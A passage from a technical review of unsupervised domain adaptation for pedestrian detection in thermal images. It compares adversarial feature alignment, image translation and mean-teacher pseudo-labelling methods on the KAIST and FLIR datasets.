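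A domain classifier gives a usable estimate of $d$. If the best classifier is wrong on a share $e_S$ of visible images and $e_T$ of thermal ones, a closely related distance is $2(1-e_S-e_T)$, which is 2 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that guesses at random. Ganin and Lempitsky show that this distance is at least as large as $d$, provided the domain classifier is flexible enough and fully trained. A weak classifier's failure to separate the cameras is therefore very little evidence that $d$ is small.

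The weak point of the argument is $C$, which depends on the features and so can change during alignment. Ganin and Lempitsky treat it as a constant because it does not depend on which classifier $h$ training produces. In an invented example, the visible error before alignment is 0.10, half the distance is 0.20 and $C$ is 0.05, so the bound is 0.35. Alignment might cut the half-distance to 0.05 but raise $C$ to 0.30 by discarding details that distinguish people from posts in thermal images. With the visible error unchanged, the bound would rise to 0.45, but the engineer would see only the fall in distance and not the rise in $C$.

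The bound also gives only an upper limit on the error. It concerns yes-or-no classification, so it does not cover box placement or give a log-average miss rate. It is useful in practice because it shows that low visible error and matched features are not enough if $C$ is large.

### Adding domain classifiers to Faster R-CNN

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Domain Adaptive Faster R-CNN for Object Detection in the Wild*, aligned features at two places in the detector and added a third loss to connect the two.

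Image-level alignment applies a domain classifier to every cell of the last feature map, so it classifies small patches rather than whole images. This helps because memory limits detector training to one or two large images per step, and on the 60 × 40 grid described earlier, each image gives the classifier 2,400 examples. The loss is meant to reduce overall differences between the domains, such as brightness, style and scale.

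Instance-level alignment applies a second domain classifier to the features of each region proposal, just before the detector decides what the region contains. It addresses differences in the objects themselves, such as appearance and size.

The consistency loss penalises disagreement between the two classifiers:

$$L_{\text{cst}}=\sum_j\left|\;\bar p - s_j\right|$$

where $\bar p$ is the image-level classifier's average output over the whole image and $s_j$ is the instance-level classifier's output for proposal $j$. With an average of 0.6 and two proposals at 0.9 and 0.5, the loss is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. The reason for this term is that the region proposal network learns from visible boxes only, so its proposals may suit visible images better. By Bayes' theorem, if a region gives no more information about the camera than the whole image does, then the position of the boxes does not depend on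 the camera.

Chen, Li and colleagues tested all this on colour images: from a computer game to the real street scenes of Cityscapes, from clear weather to artificial fog, and from KITTI, another street dataset, to Cityscapes. These are the average precision scores, in per cent:

| Alignment | Game to street, cars | Clear to fog, people | KITTI to Cityscapes, cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.1 | 17.8 | 30.2 |
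| Image-level | 33.0 | 22.9 | 36.6 |
| Instance-level | 35.8 | 23.6 | 34.6 |
| Both | 37.9 | 24.2 | 37.3 |
| Both, with consistency | 39.0 | 25.0 | 38.5 |

Each alignment helps in all three tests, and using both helps more than either alone. Instance-level alignment contributes more when adapting from game images to street images, while image-level alignment contributes more from KITTI to Cityscapes. The consistency loss adds about a point. From KITTI to Cityscapes, it also raises the average overlap between each labelled object and its best proposal from 28.5% to 30.3%, compared with 18.8% without adaptation.

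Instance-level alignment depends on good proposals. When Chen, Li and colleagues enlarged or shrank the target images, its performance dropped more than that of image-level alignment, and they suggest badly placed proposals were the cause. Such proposals contain mostly background, so the classifier would align visible people with patches of thermal road. The risk is greater when adapting from visible to thermal images, because a detector trained on visible images initially finds few pedestrians in thermal ones.

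### Strong alignment of texture, weak alignment of scenes

Two collections of street images can differ in content as well as in appearance. If one shows busy streets and the other empty ones, removing everything that distinguishes the collections from the features also removes information about how crowded a street is. To avoid this, Saito, Ushiku and colleagues (2018) aligned small details fully but whole scenes only partly. Their method, presented in *Strong-Weak Distribution Alignment for Adaptive Object Detection*, is usually called SWDA.

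To align the details, they placed a domain classifier on an early layer and applied it to one cell at a time, so it could use only texture and colour. To align the whole scene, they placed another just before the region proposal network and replaced the loss $-\ln q$ with the focal loss, $-(1-q)^\gamma\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability the classifier gives to the correct domain. The focal loss gives little weight to images that the classifier already identifies with confidence. With $\gamma=3$, an image at $q=0.9$ has a weight of $0.1^3=0.001$ and one at $q=0.5$ has a weight of $0.5^3=0.125$.

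| Probability of the correct domain | Focal weight | Gradient, ordinary loss | Gradient, focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.027 | 0.30 | 0.028 |
| 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.0004 |

The gradient sizes here are those at the classifier's output, before reversal. An ambiguous image has five times as much influence as an easily identified one with the ordinary loss, and about 500 times as much with the focal loss. Scenes that could belong to either collection move closer together, and the others stay roughly where they are.

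The strongest evidence for this comes from adapting a detector from Pascal dataset photographs to cartoon-like clip art. The scores are mAP percentages. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Harmonizing Transferability and Discriminability for Adapting Object Detectors*, list the clip-art score for Domain Adaptive Faster R-CNN, and the rest come from Saito and colleagues.

| Method | On photographs | On clip art |
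|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 77.5 | 27.8 |
| Whole-scene alignment, ordinary loss | 73.6 | 25.6 |
| Domain Adaptive Faster R-CNN | 66.4 | 19.8 |
| Whole-scene alignment, focal loss | 78.0 | 36.4 |
| Full SWDA | 77.0 | 38.1 |

Full alignment scored 2.2 points lower than no alignment, but changing only the loss function raised the score to 8.6 points above no alignment. Full alignment did help between clear and foggy versions of the same street images, where every scene has an exact counterpart. It raised the score from 20.3 to 27.5, and SWDA reached 34.3.

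Saito and colleagues also took summaries from inside both domain classifiers, called context vectors, and passed them to the final stage of the detector. The detection loss then also trains the domain classifiers, which stabilizes them. They found no benefit from instance-level alignment or the consistency loss. This contradicts the results of Chen, Li and colleagues, possibly because the two groups used different implementations.

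It is less clear how well focal weighting suits visible and thermal images. If the domain classifier confidently classifies nearly every thermal image correctly, nearly every weight is close to zero and training barely aligns the scene-level features. The local details then have to be aligned first, to make the two types of image harder to distinguish. Converting the visible training images to greyscale also helps by removing colour, an obvious clue.

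Chen, Zheng and colleagues proposed HTCN, which varies the strength of alignment further. They call features transferable if they look the same in both domains and discriminable if they still separate one object from another. They argue that adversarial training can make features more transferable but less discriminable, which lowers $d$ in the bound but raises $C$.

HTCN gives each image a weight of $1+v$, where $v$ is the entropy of the domain classifier's output, a measure of its uncertainty. With natural logarithms, an image has a weight of 1.69 when the classifier outputs 0.5 and 1.06 when it outputs 0.99, a much smaller difference than focal weighting gives. HTCN also combines each proposal's features with context from the whole image before aligning them, and it fills the space between the domains with images translated by CycleGAN.

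Within each image, HTCN multiplies the features of every small region by $2-v$. This gives more weight to regions whose domain the classifier recognises easily, the reverse of the rule for whole images. Chen, Zheng and colleagues regard such regions as more transferable, which is hard to reconcile with their reasoning about whole images. In practice, the regional weights emphasise the edges of objects, and removing them only lowers the score in fog from 39.8 to 38.9. Removing both the image weights and the translated images lowers it to 34.7.

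In fog, HTCN nearly matched a detector trained on labelled foggy images, which scored 40.3. For people, the two scores were equal, at 33.2. But the fog was artificial and the streets were the same, so a carmaker should not expect as much when adapting a detector to a different camera.

### Unpaired does not mean unlabelled

Kim, Joung and colleagues made an early attempt to align visible and thermal features for pedestrian detection in *Unpaired Cross-Spectral Pedestrian Detection Via Adversarial Feature Learning* (2019). They used one network to extract features from colour images, another for thermal images, and a single detection network for both. An adversarial loss on the intermediate features aligned the two sets of features without requiring paired images. They report better results on KAIST than earlier methods.

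Kim and colleagues call their setting "unpaired", but their abstract does not mention doing without labels for the thermal images. Marnissi and colleagues, who cite this work, write that earlier visible-thermal adaptation methods for detection needed labels in both domains. If that includes Kim and colleagues' method, they improved a detector that had also learned from labelled boxes in thermal images, and their scores cannot be compared with those of a method trained without thermal labels.

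Separate networks also work better when the thermal images are labelled. Without thermal boxes, the thermal network has no detection loss, so only the domain classifier trains it. It could then produce features that the classifier can't tell from visible ones but that no longer help detect pedestrians. When both kinds of image share one backbone, training on the visible boxes at least keeps the shared filters useful for finding people. If the networks are separate and there are no thermal labels, starting the thermal network as a copy of the visible one and limiting how far it can drift reduces the risk of losing those useful features.

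### A visible-to-thermal detector without thermal labels

Marnissi and colleagues say their detector is the first to adapt between visible and thermal images without thermal labels. They combined the existing methods in one Faster R-CNN with four domain classifiers. The first two classifiers follow SWDA and HTCN and act on the backbone. The other two follow Domain Adaptive Faster R-CNN and act on the later stage.

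| Loss | What it aligns | Contribution of one thermal image |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Each cell of an early feature map | Average of $(1-a)^2$ over all cells |
| Global | The scene, from the last backbone features | $-(1-q)^3\ln q$ |
| Image-level | Each cell of the last feature map | $-\sum\ln p$ over all cells |
| Instance-level | Each region proposal | $-\sum\ln s_j$ over all proposals |
| Consistency | The image-level and instance-level outputs | $\sum_j\lvert\bar p-s_j\rvert$ |

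Here $a$, $q$, $p$ and $s_j$ are the four classifiers' outputs for "thermal". A visible image contributes the same expressions with its own label, and each adversarial loss is half the sum of its visible and thermal parts. The overall loss is

$$L=L_{\text{det}}+\lambda\,(L_{\text{loc}}+L_{\text{glob}}+L_{\text{img}}+L_{\text{ins}}+L_{\text{cst}})$$

with gradient reversal between the features and the domain classifiers. Each training step uses one labelled visible image and one unlabelled thermal image:

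1. Pass both images through the backbone and compute the local and global losses.
2. Compute the image-level loss on the feature map and the instance-level loss on the proposals.
3. Compute the consistency loss from the outputs of those two classifiers.
4. Compute the detection loss on the visible image alone.
5. Update each domain classifier to reduce its own loss. Update the detector to reduce the detection loss and increase the adversarial losses, weighted by $\lambda$.

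Marnissi and colleagues used ResNet-101, a deep network pretrained on ImageNet photographs, as the backbone. They scaled the shorter side of each image to 600 pixels, set $\lambda$ to 0.1 and the focal exponent to 3, and trained for 6 epochs. The learning rate started at 0.001 and was scheduled to fall to 0.0001 after 50,000 steps.

The training schedule and the published pseudocode could both mislead anyone reproducing this method. Six passes through the 7,601 training images of each kind take about 45,600 steps and end before the learning rate falls, so the schedule makes sense only if an epoch was a longer block, such as 10,000 steps. The pseudocode groups the consistency loss with the adversarial losses and subtracts its gradient when updating the detector. Taken literally, this would make the image-level and instance-level classifiers disagree more, although the loss is meant to make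 them agree.

The test set had 2,252 thermal images from KAIST, 1,455 by day and 797 by night. These are the log-average miss rates, in per cent:

| Method | All | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on visible images, no adaptation | 87.1 | – | – |
| Domain Adaptive Faster R-CNN | 61.97 | 66.12 | 50.56 |
| SWDA | 58.42 | 64.29 | 42.59 |
| HTCN | 49.01 | 55.62 | 31.93 |
| Marnissi and colleagues | 44.60 | 50.29 | 28.79 |

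Every alignment method removed a large part of the loss without using any thermal labels. This is the best evidence here that adversarial alignment can work between visible and thermal images. The adapted detector did much better at night, when the carmaker needs it most, probably because people stand out more in thermal images after dark.

The paper calls its gains "relative" reductions in error, but they are differences in percentage points. The error falls from 87.1% to 44.60%, a drop of 42.5 points, or a relative reduction of 49%. The improvement over HTCN is 4.41 points, or 9% in relative terms.

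The adapted detector also improved on visible images, with a miss rate of 40.01%, compared with 48.59% for the unadapted one, so one network could serve both cameras. Training with thermal images may have kept the backbone from relying on accidental details of the visible ones. Marnissi and colleagues removed one component at a time in their ablation, but they reported results only for thermal images, so it doesn't show which component caused the improvement on visible images.

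| Removed | Miss rate on thermal images | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.46 | – |
| Image-level, instance-level and consistency losses | 49.01 | 4.6 |
| Local alignment | 51.00 | 6.5 |
| Context vectors | 55.76 | 11.3 |
| Global alignment | 66.00 | 21.5 |

(The full detector scores 44.46% in this table and 44.60% elsewhere in the paper. The difference is too small to matter.)

Global alignment contributed by far the most. Without it, the detector did worse than Domain Adaptive Faster R-CNN, which has neither local alignment nor context vectors. So focal weighting did not switch off the global loss here, even though the cameras are so different. But the visible and thermal training images came from the same KAIST drives, so every scene had a counterpart even though the training did not use the pairs. The fog experiments showed that aligning whole scenes works best under these conditions.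 With images from different cities, the global loss might help less or do harm.

The 49.01% in the ablation is exactly the score given for HTCN. The network borrows its attention masks and its way of combining context from HTCN, so without the later-stage losses it is probably close to HTCN, and the two figures may come from one run. If so, the ablation and the comparison with HTCN are the same evidence. With no repeated runs, it's hard to say how much of the 4.4 points is due to chance.

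The results don't include an oracle, so the share of the gap recovered is unknown. The YOLOv3 detector that Xie and colleagues trained on KAIST's thermal labels missed 31.05% overall and 15.40% at night. If that detector stands in for the oracle, the adapted detector recovered about three-quarters of the gap overall but still missed nearly twice as many people at night. This comparison is rough because the detectors differ and the test images may too. The test also left out hidden pedestrians and anyone less than about 50 pixels tall. With the lens assumed earlier, the height limit again excludes anyone 32 m away, the stopping distance at 40 mph.

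Later researchers have been less confident in alignment alone. In *SS-DC*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that visible and infrared images differ so much that alignment disturbs the detector's training. In their comparison on FLIR, SWDA scored 38.29, against 37.73 without adaptation. Their own detector relies on pseudo-labels and avoids forcing the original features to match. The survey *Deep learning based infrared small object segmentation* (2025) describes a method that combines the two approaches, using adversarial alignment to make the pseudo-labels more accurate. It also notes that most adaptation methods for infrared images deal with short distances, which leaves them largely untested on distant pedestrians.

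The results on KAIST and FLIR are hard to reconcile because the two comparisons used different metrics, training sets and implementations. The KAIST evaluation also covers only pedestrians, while FLIR includes bicycles and cars. A builder would therefore need to test adversarial alignment on the actual cameras before relying on it.

### Which layers to align, and how strongly

The KAIST ablation suggests starting with global alignment at the end of the backbone and then adding local alignment on an early layer. Saito and colleagues placed the local classifier after the third of five blocks in VGG-16 and after the first group of blocks in ResNet-101. Ganin and Lempitsky suggest choosing a layer by measuring the distance between the two domains' average features, which doesn't require target labels.

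Instance-level alignment should probably wait until the detector places its thermal proposals reasonably well. An engineer can check this by looking at the proposals on a few dozen thermal images. If most of the proposals contain only road or sky, the instance-level classifier has few pedestrian examples to learn from.

Published values of $\lambda$ range from 0.1 to 1. Chen, Li and colleagues used 0.1, as did Marnissi and colleagues. SWDA and HTCN used 1 in most experiments and 0.1 for adapting from game images. Ganin and Lempitsky increased it during training:

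$$\lambda=\frac{2}{1+e^{-10s}}-1$$

where $s$ is the share of training completed. This gives 0.05 after 1% of the training, 0.46 after 10% and 0.99 halfway through. The domain classifier's gradients are mostly noise at first, and a slow start keeps them from disturbing the backbone. The focal exponent matters too. In adapting from game images to real streets, Saito and colleagues raised the average precision for cars from 38.2 to 42.3 by reducing the exponent from 5 to 3.

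The effect of $\lambda$ depends on the exact form of the losses. As printed, the image-level loss is a sum over all cells, while the local loss is an average. On a grid of 2,400 cells, the sum starts at about 1,660 and the average at 0.25, so with the same $\lambda$ the image-level loss would overwhelm the other losses. Averaging every loss over its cells or proposals avoids this and keeps the effect of $\lambda$ from depending on image size.

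### Signs that training is failing

Without thermal labels, an engineer can still track the domain classifier's loss and the detector's score on held-out visible images. Ganin and Lempitsky found that adaptation tended to succeed when error on the source domain was low and the domain classifier's error was high.

A domain classifier that can only guess has a loss of 0.69 with ordinary cross-entropy, 0.087 with a focal exponent of 3, and 0.25 with the squared error used for local alignment. A low focal loss may therefore come from the weighting rather than from a confident classifier, so it is safer to record accuracy as well.

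| Domain classifier | Score on visible images | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly always right | Good | The features are not aligned, because $\lambda$ is too small or the reversed gradient has vanished |
| Right about half the time | Good | Alignment may have worked, or the classifier may be too weak |
| Right about half the time | Falling | The backbone is discarding details that the detector needs |
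| Often wrong, with a loss that swings widely | Unstable | The backbone is changing faster than the classifier can follow, and a smaller $\lambda$ may help |

The engineer can check whether the classifier is merely weak by freezing the backbone and training a new, larger domain classifier on its features. If the new classifier mislabels only 10% of visible images and 10% of thermal images, the earlier formula gives a distance of 1.6 out of a possible 2, so the features are still far apart.

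A falling score on visible images is a useful warning that adaptation is failing. In the clip-art experiment, the two methods that scored below the unadapted detector on the target had also lost 3.9 and 11.1 points on the original photographs, so an engineer could have spotted both failures without target labels. A stable visible score is weaker evidence that adaptation has worked, because the backbone can give posts in thermal images the features of pedestrians in visible images without worsening either measurement. Only labelled thermal images will reveal that error.

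## Translating images and training on pseudo-labels

Adversarial alignment does not supply boxes for thermal images, so the detection loss still cannot be computed on them. Two other approaches supply boxes. Translation makes a labelled visible image look thermal and reuses its boxes. Pseudo-labelling runs a detector on real thermal images and uses its confident predictions as labels. Researchers often combine these approaches with adversarial alignment, but some recent detectors use no alignment.

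### Translating without pairs

With paired images, an engineer can train a translator by penalising the difference between its output and the real thermal image of the same scene. CycleGAN works with unpaired images. One translator, $G_T$, turns visible images into thermal ones, and another, $G_V$, turns thermal images into visible ones. Two other networks, called discriminators, predict whether an image is real or translated. The translators learn to produce images that the discriminators misclassify, much as a backbone learns to produce features that a domain classifier misclassifies.

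The discriminators alone would not preserve the scene, because a translator could turn every street into the same convincing thermal picture of an empty road. CycleGAN therefore adds a cycle-consistency loss, which requires an image translated there and back to return to what it was:

$$L_{\text{cyc}}=\lvert G_V(G_T(v))-v\rvert+\lvert G_T(G_V(t))-t\rvert$$

$v$ is a visible image, $t$ is a thermal one, and the bars stand for the absolute difference summed over all pixels. If a pixel's brightness is 0.6 in the visible image, 0.9 in the thermal version, and 0.5 after translation back to visible, it adds 0.1 to the loss.

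The cycle loss measures whether the original image can be recovered, so it can be zero even when the translation is wrong. Suppose $G_T$ draws every pedestrian as a post and every post as a pedestrian, and $G_V$ swaps them back. The loss is zero, but the original pedestrian boxes now mark posts in the translated images. Feature alignment can fail in the same way, but with translation an engineer can spot the failure by drawing the original boxes on a sample of translated images.

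Translating the image back to visible light causes another problem. $G_V$ has to restore the original colours, but a thermal image does not show whether a jacket is red or blue. $G_T$ can encode the colour in faint patterns that no thermal camera would produce, so that $G_V$ can recover it, and the detector may then learn to rely on these patterns.

### Early translation methods

Guo, Huynh and Solh, in *Domain-Adaptive Pedestrian Detection in Thermal Images* (2019), used this kind of translator on 122,187 colour images from the Caltech dataset. They mixed the results with 7,668 labelled thermal images from KAIST and trained Faster R-CNN on both. The translator needed no pairs, but the detector did need thermal labels, so the method extends a small labelled thermal set and does not replace it. These are the log-average miss rates on KAIST's thermal images, in per cent:

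| Training images and backbone | All | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real thermal only, VGG-16 | 58.26 | 63.90 | 44.88 |
| Real and translated, translator trained together with the detector, VGG-16 | 51.09 | 56.81 | 37.18 |
| Real and translated, translator trained first, VGG-16 | 46.30 | 53.37 | 31.63 |
| Real and translated, translator trained first, ResNet-101 | 42.65 | 49.59 | 26.70 |

With the same backbone, translated images cut the night miss rate by 13 points. Training the translator and detector together worked less well than training them one after the other. In joint training, the detection loss also changes the translator, which may then generate people who are easy to detect rather than realistic.

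Guo and colleagues also list a detector labelled "rgb-thermal", with a miss rate of 57.88%. If it was trained on the colour images without translation, as the name suggests, then nearly all of the gain came from the thermal appearance rather than the extra pedestrians.

The thermal labels bought surprisingly little. Marnissi and colleagues' adversarial detector, which used none, reached 44.60% with the same ResNet-101 backbone and a test set of the same size, only 2 points worse. (Guo and colleagues print their range of false-alarm rates as 0.01 to 10 per image. Unless that is a misprint for 1, the usual formula would give them higher miss rates.)

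Bongini, Berlincioni and colleagues (2021) gained much less from translated images in *Partially fake it till you make it*. Adding the images to the 8,862 labelled thermal frames in FLIR's training set raised mAP by only 0.3 points. One possible reason is that KAIST's training images show few different people, so Guo and colleagues had more to gain from Caltech's pedestrians.

Bongini and colleagues did better by placing computer-generated people in real thermal scenes and using a translator to make them look more realistic. Their method reached an mAP of 76.4, compared with 75 for the best conventional method, which moves or distorts the contents of labelled boxes. An artist only had to model the people and cars, since the rest of each scene was a real thermal image. The translator also learned to add the warm patch that a hot engine leaves on the road under a car.

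In *Borrow from Anywhere* (2019), Devaguptapu, Akolekar and colleagues translated images in the opposite direction, from thermal to visible, while the detector was running. One branch of their Faster R-CNN received the thermal image, the other received the translated visible version, and a small layer merged their features. The visible branch could start from weights trained on COCO, a large collection of labelled photographs.

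On FLIR, this raised the average precision for people from 54.69 to 64.47 and the mAP from 53.97 to 61.54. With only a quarter of the thermal training set, the mAP was 57.26, higher than the ordinary detector's with the full set. A carmaker that can afford a few thousand thermal labels could therefore use this method to train a more accurate detector with them.

The contribution of the translation itself is less clear. The translated pictures looked little like real photographs, and the choice of photographs for pretraining the second branch changed the mAP by 3 points. Devaguptapu and colleagues did not test a second branch that received the untranslated thermal image, which would have separated the effect of translation from that of the extra pretrained network. Their detector also took 0.11 seconds per image instead of 0.08, and a car at 40 mph travels about half a metre in the extra 0.03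 seconds.

### Why colour does not reveal temperature

The thermal radiation a surface emits depends on its temperature and its emissivity (how efficiently it radiates), and a colour image records neither. Black and white paint look very different in a colour image, but both radiate well at thermal wavelengths. Two identical cars can look the same in colour even if one arrived five minutes ago and has a hot bonnet, while the other has been parked all night.

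A translator can only estimate temperature, and its training determines how. If half the parked cars in the training pairs have bonnets 30 °C warmer than the air and the other half have bonnets at air temperature, a translator that minimises squared error does best by drawing every bonnet 15 °C warmer than the air, which is wrong for every car.

The translator's guess is better for pedestrians because most of them are warmer than the street. But a translator that has learned this will probably draw nearly everyone as a bright figure, even someone in a heavy coat in strong wind or someone walking past a sun-warmed wall. The training set will then contain too few people who blend into the background, who are the hardest for the detector to find.

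### Diffusion and flow translators

Newer image generators, such as diffusion models and the closely related flow-matching models, turn random noise into a picture in many small steps. An engineer can steer the process with a colour image so that the result keeps the layout of the scene. Different starting noise gives a different thermal version, with a warm road in one and a cold road in another, so the generator does not have to produce an average of the possible versions.

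In *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) measured how much such translations help a detector. They studied vehicles seen from drones, so the results may not carry over to pedestrians seen from a car. They trained the translators on visible-thermal pairs from three datasets and translated labelled colour images from two others, Kust4K and VTUAV. The detector's training data already included labelled thermal images from the first three datasets. The table gives the detector's mAP on real thermal images, averaged over several IoU thresholds.

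| Added to the detector's training set | Kust4K | VTUAV |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.8 | 25.6 |
| Colour images | 57.1 | 30.1 |
| The same images in greyscale | 59.3 | 33.7 |
| Translations by Stable Diffusion | 60.0 | 37.3 |
| Greyscale images and Stable Diffusion translations | 62.4 | 40.2 |
| Translations by a FLUX image editor | 46.3 | 21.1 |
| Real thermal images with labels | 67.5 | 52.3 |

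On Kust4K, converting the images to greyscale gained 8.5 points and translating them gained 9.2, a difference no larger than the variation between training runs. Most of the benefit therefore came from showing the detector new scenes, and the thermal appearance added little. On VTUAV, whose drones flew lower and whose images look less like the original training set, translation scored 3.6 points more than greyscale.

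Using greyscale and translated images together worked better than using either alone, but it closed only 69% of the gap to real thermal images on Kust4K and 55% on VTUAV.

Deliberately varying the thermal style also helped on VTUAV. Eker and colleagues trained the translator with information about which dataset each image pair came from, then used it to generate every image in all three datasets' styles. This raised the mAP from 37.3 to 40.6, while generating three versions from different random noise raised it to 38.4. Neither method clearly improved results on Kust4K.

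Adding images edited by FLUX gave worse results than adding none because the editor sometimes moved the vehicles, so their boxes no longer fitted. Such shifts would be especially harmful for small pedestrians. If a person is 37 pixels tall and 15 wide, a sideways shift of more than 5 pixels reduces the IoU with the original box to below 0.5.

Eker and colleagues cite a more successful attempt by Clouser and colleagues, who adapted a flow-matching model from the FLUX family and improved infrared detection. But Clouser's group used visible-thermal pairs from the domain where they tested the detector, so a carmaker without such pairs can't count on the same result.

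A translation method's score should be compared with the score from greyscale conversion, which takes almost no computation and cannot change a pedestrian's position in the image. Inverting the brightness of some training images also takes little computation. Eker and colleagues did this throughout, so that the detector learned to recognise objects both brighter and darker than their background.

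### The mean teacher, step by step

Pseudo-labels avoid the problem of invented temperatures because the detector trains on real thermal images. The risk is that some of the boxes are wrong. The mean teacher, the usual training scheme, works like this:

1. Train a detector on labelled visible images.
2. Make two copies of it, the teacher and the student.
3. Give the teacher a thermal image with light changes, such as a mirror flip. Keep the predictions above a confidence threshold as pseudo-labels.
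4. Give the student the same image with stronger changes, such as blur or blanked-out patches. Train it on the pseudo-labels, and on labelled visible images in the same step.
5. Move the teacher's weights slightly towards the student's, and repeat from step 3 with other images.

The last step uses a moving average:

$$\theta_{\text{teacher}}\leftarrow\alpha\,\theta_{\text{teacher}}+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{student}}$$

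With $\alpha=0.999$, a weight of 1 in the teacher and 2 in the student gives a new teacher weight of 1.001. If the student's weight stayed at 2, the teacher's would take about 700 steps to reach 1.5. The student's weights fluctuate from one batch of images to the next, and averaging smooths out much of this. The student can improve on its teacher's labels because it is trained to detect the same people in harder versions of the images.

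The confidence threshold determines which mistakes enter the training set. Suppose the teacher detects three pedestrians with confidences of 0.93, 0.84 and 0.55, and wrongly labels a warm bin as a person at 0.81. A threshold of 0.8 keeps two pedestrians and the bin. The third pedestrian gets no box, so the student learns to treat that person as background unless the loss ignores uncertain regions. Raising the threshold to 0.9 removes the bin, but also the pedestrian at 0.84.

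The first teacher is trained only on visible images. On KAIST, such a detector missed most of the pedestrians in thermal images, which would leave very few correct pseudo-labels for training. Adversarial alignment or translation can help by making the first teacher better at detecting pedestrians in thermal images.

### SGADA: pseudo-labels after adversarial alignment

Akkaya, Altinel and Halici (2021), in *Self-training Guided Adversarial Domain Adaptation For Thermal Imagery*, combined the two methods in this order. Their system, SGADA, classifies objects already cropped from the image, so it does not need to find them. The labelled visible crops came from COCO and the unlabelled thermal crops from FLIR, with three classes: bicycle, car and person.

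They first trained a feature extractor and a classifier on the visible crops. They then kept both fixed and trained a copy of the feature extractor adversarially on thermal crops. This is an existing method called ADDA, which uses a separate feature extractor for each camera. The thermal extractor learns from the domain classifier's loss with the labels swapped, which is the alternative to gradient reversal described earlier.

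SGADA then selects pseudo-labels using two classifiers. The object classifier must be at least 79% confident, and the domain classifier must either classify the thermal crop as visible or classify it as thermal with less than 87% confidence. This is meant to select predictions on crops whose features resemble the labelled data. Finally, Akkaya and colleagues added the pseudo-labels and continued the adversarial training.

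Using the object classifier's confidence alone, SGADA selected 20,323 crops as people, and 93% of them were correct. Adding the second threshold raised this to 97% but left only 3,558 crops. It discarded the people who looked least like the pedestrians in visible images, and the network probably had the most to learn from them.

| Method | Accuracy for people, % | Average over three classes, % |
|---|---|---|
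| Visible labels only | 86.52 | 80.10 |
| Gradient reversal (Ganin and Lempitsky's method) | 96.24 | 89.82 |
| ADDA | 89.10 | 90.90 |
| SGADA | 92.03 | 91.20 |
| Thermal labels | 96.35 | 94.24 |

Most of the improvement came from adversarial alignment. ADDA raised average accuracy by 10.8 points, and the pseudo-labels added only 0.3. On people alone, gradient reversal without pseudo-labels was almost as accurate as training on thermal labels. SGADA's higher average comes from bicycles, which matter less for pedestrian detection.

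### D3T and SS-DC

D3T (Do, Kim and colleagues, 2024) has one teacher model for visible images and another for thermal images, and training alternates between the two.

SS-DC, by Zhang and colleagues, uses a single teacher and a transformer detector. It builds on the variation in lighting already present in visible images, which includes daylight, darkness and glare. Pedestrian features that stay consistent across these conditions are more likely to stay consistent between visible and thermal cameras too.

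Zhang and colleagues look for such features in an image's frequencies. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of regular waves of brightness. Broad waves represent gradual shading, and narrow ones represent edges and fine texture. A bank of 100 filters divides the waves into bands by width, and a small network sets how much of each band to keep. The portions kept form the shared part of the image, and the rest is specific to the lighting or camera.

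If the separation is clean, filtering the shared part again should change almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues therefore filter three times and penalise inconsistent results:

$$L_{\text{sep}}=\frac{\big(r(b,b')+r(b,b'')\big)^2}{\big(r(a,a')\;r(a,a'')\big)^k+\epsilon}$$

Here $a$ is the shared part and $b$ the remainder after the first pass, and the primes mark the second and third passes. $r$ is the correlation between two results, $k$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. With $k=2$, the loss is 0.17 if the shared parts correlate at 0.9 and 0.8 and the remainders at 0.2 and 0.1. It rises to 23 if the shared parts correlate at 0.5 and the remainders at 0.6.

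No term in this loss compares a day image with a night image, so a filter could achieve a low loss by splitting images consistently in a way unrelated to lighting. Only training on the labelled boxes favours a useful split, because the detector has to find people in visible images from every condition.

The detector uses the shared part to strengthen the backbone's features and receives the remainder as a separate input, which it can learn to discount. Every 500 steps, training pulls the student halfway back towards the teacher to keep it from drifting too far. In an ablation on a larger FLIR dataset, separating the frequencies added 3.9 points of mAP to an ordinary mean teacher. Combining them more fully with the backbone's features added 1.8 points, and the pull towards the teacher, together with further tuning, added 1.0.

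### The comparison on FLIR

Zhang and colleagues compared SS-DC with earlier methods on the original FLIR dataset. Training used 2,064 labelled visible images and 2,064 unlabelled thermal ones, and the test set had 1,013 thermal images. The scores are average precision for people and mAP over people, bicycles and cars.

| Method | Main approach | People | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | Visible labels, no adaptation | 28.51 | 37.73 |
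| SWDA | Adversarial alignment of texture and scenes | 30.91 | 38.29 |
| EPM | Feature alignment that emphasises the centres of objects | 40.97 | 44.60 |
| HT | Mean teacher that weights examples by consistency | 70.87 | 65.81 |
| D3T | One teacher per camera | 70.77 | 69.30 |
| SS-DC | Mean teacher with separated frequencies | 74.25 | 72.43 |
| Oracle | Thermal labels | 74.80 | 71.69 |

All three methods with a mean teacher scored more than 20 points above the better alignment method. SS-DC beat the oracle overall, but only because of bicycles, where it scored 61.21 against the oracle's 54.72. It scored just below the oracle for people and 3.7 points below it for cars. The thermal training set probably contained few bicycles, so the labelled ones in the visible images helped.

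D3T's extra teacher made no difference to pedestrian detection in this comparison, since HT scored the same for people. SS-DC recovered 99% of the gap between the source-only and oracle scores for people. That percentage is meaningful because SS-DC, the source-only detector and the oracle are all transformers. HT and D3T are built on convolutional networks, and the comparison doesn't include their own unadapted and oracle scores, so it can't provide an equivalent percentage for them.

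The same problem affects SWDA's gain of only 0.56 points, which is puzzling after its large gain on KAIST. Saito and colleagues built SWDA on Faster R-CNN, but the source-only score here comes from a transformer. The gain therefore compares two detector designs and does not measure how much alignment improved SWDA's own starting point. Zhang and colleagues also cite a different paper for the SWDA row, so it is unclear whose implementation produced the score.

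The choice of metric and classes explains less. SWDA scored 2 points lower than the source-only detector for cars, which lowers its average, but even for people it scored only 2.4 points higher. Average precision also covers settings with more false alarms than the log-average miss rate allows, which could shrink a gain but is unlikely to hide one as large as the one on KAIST.

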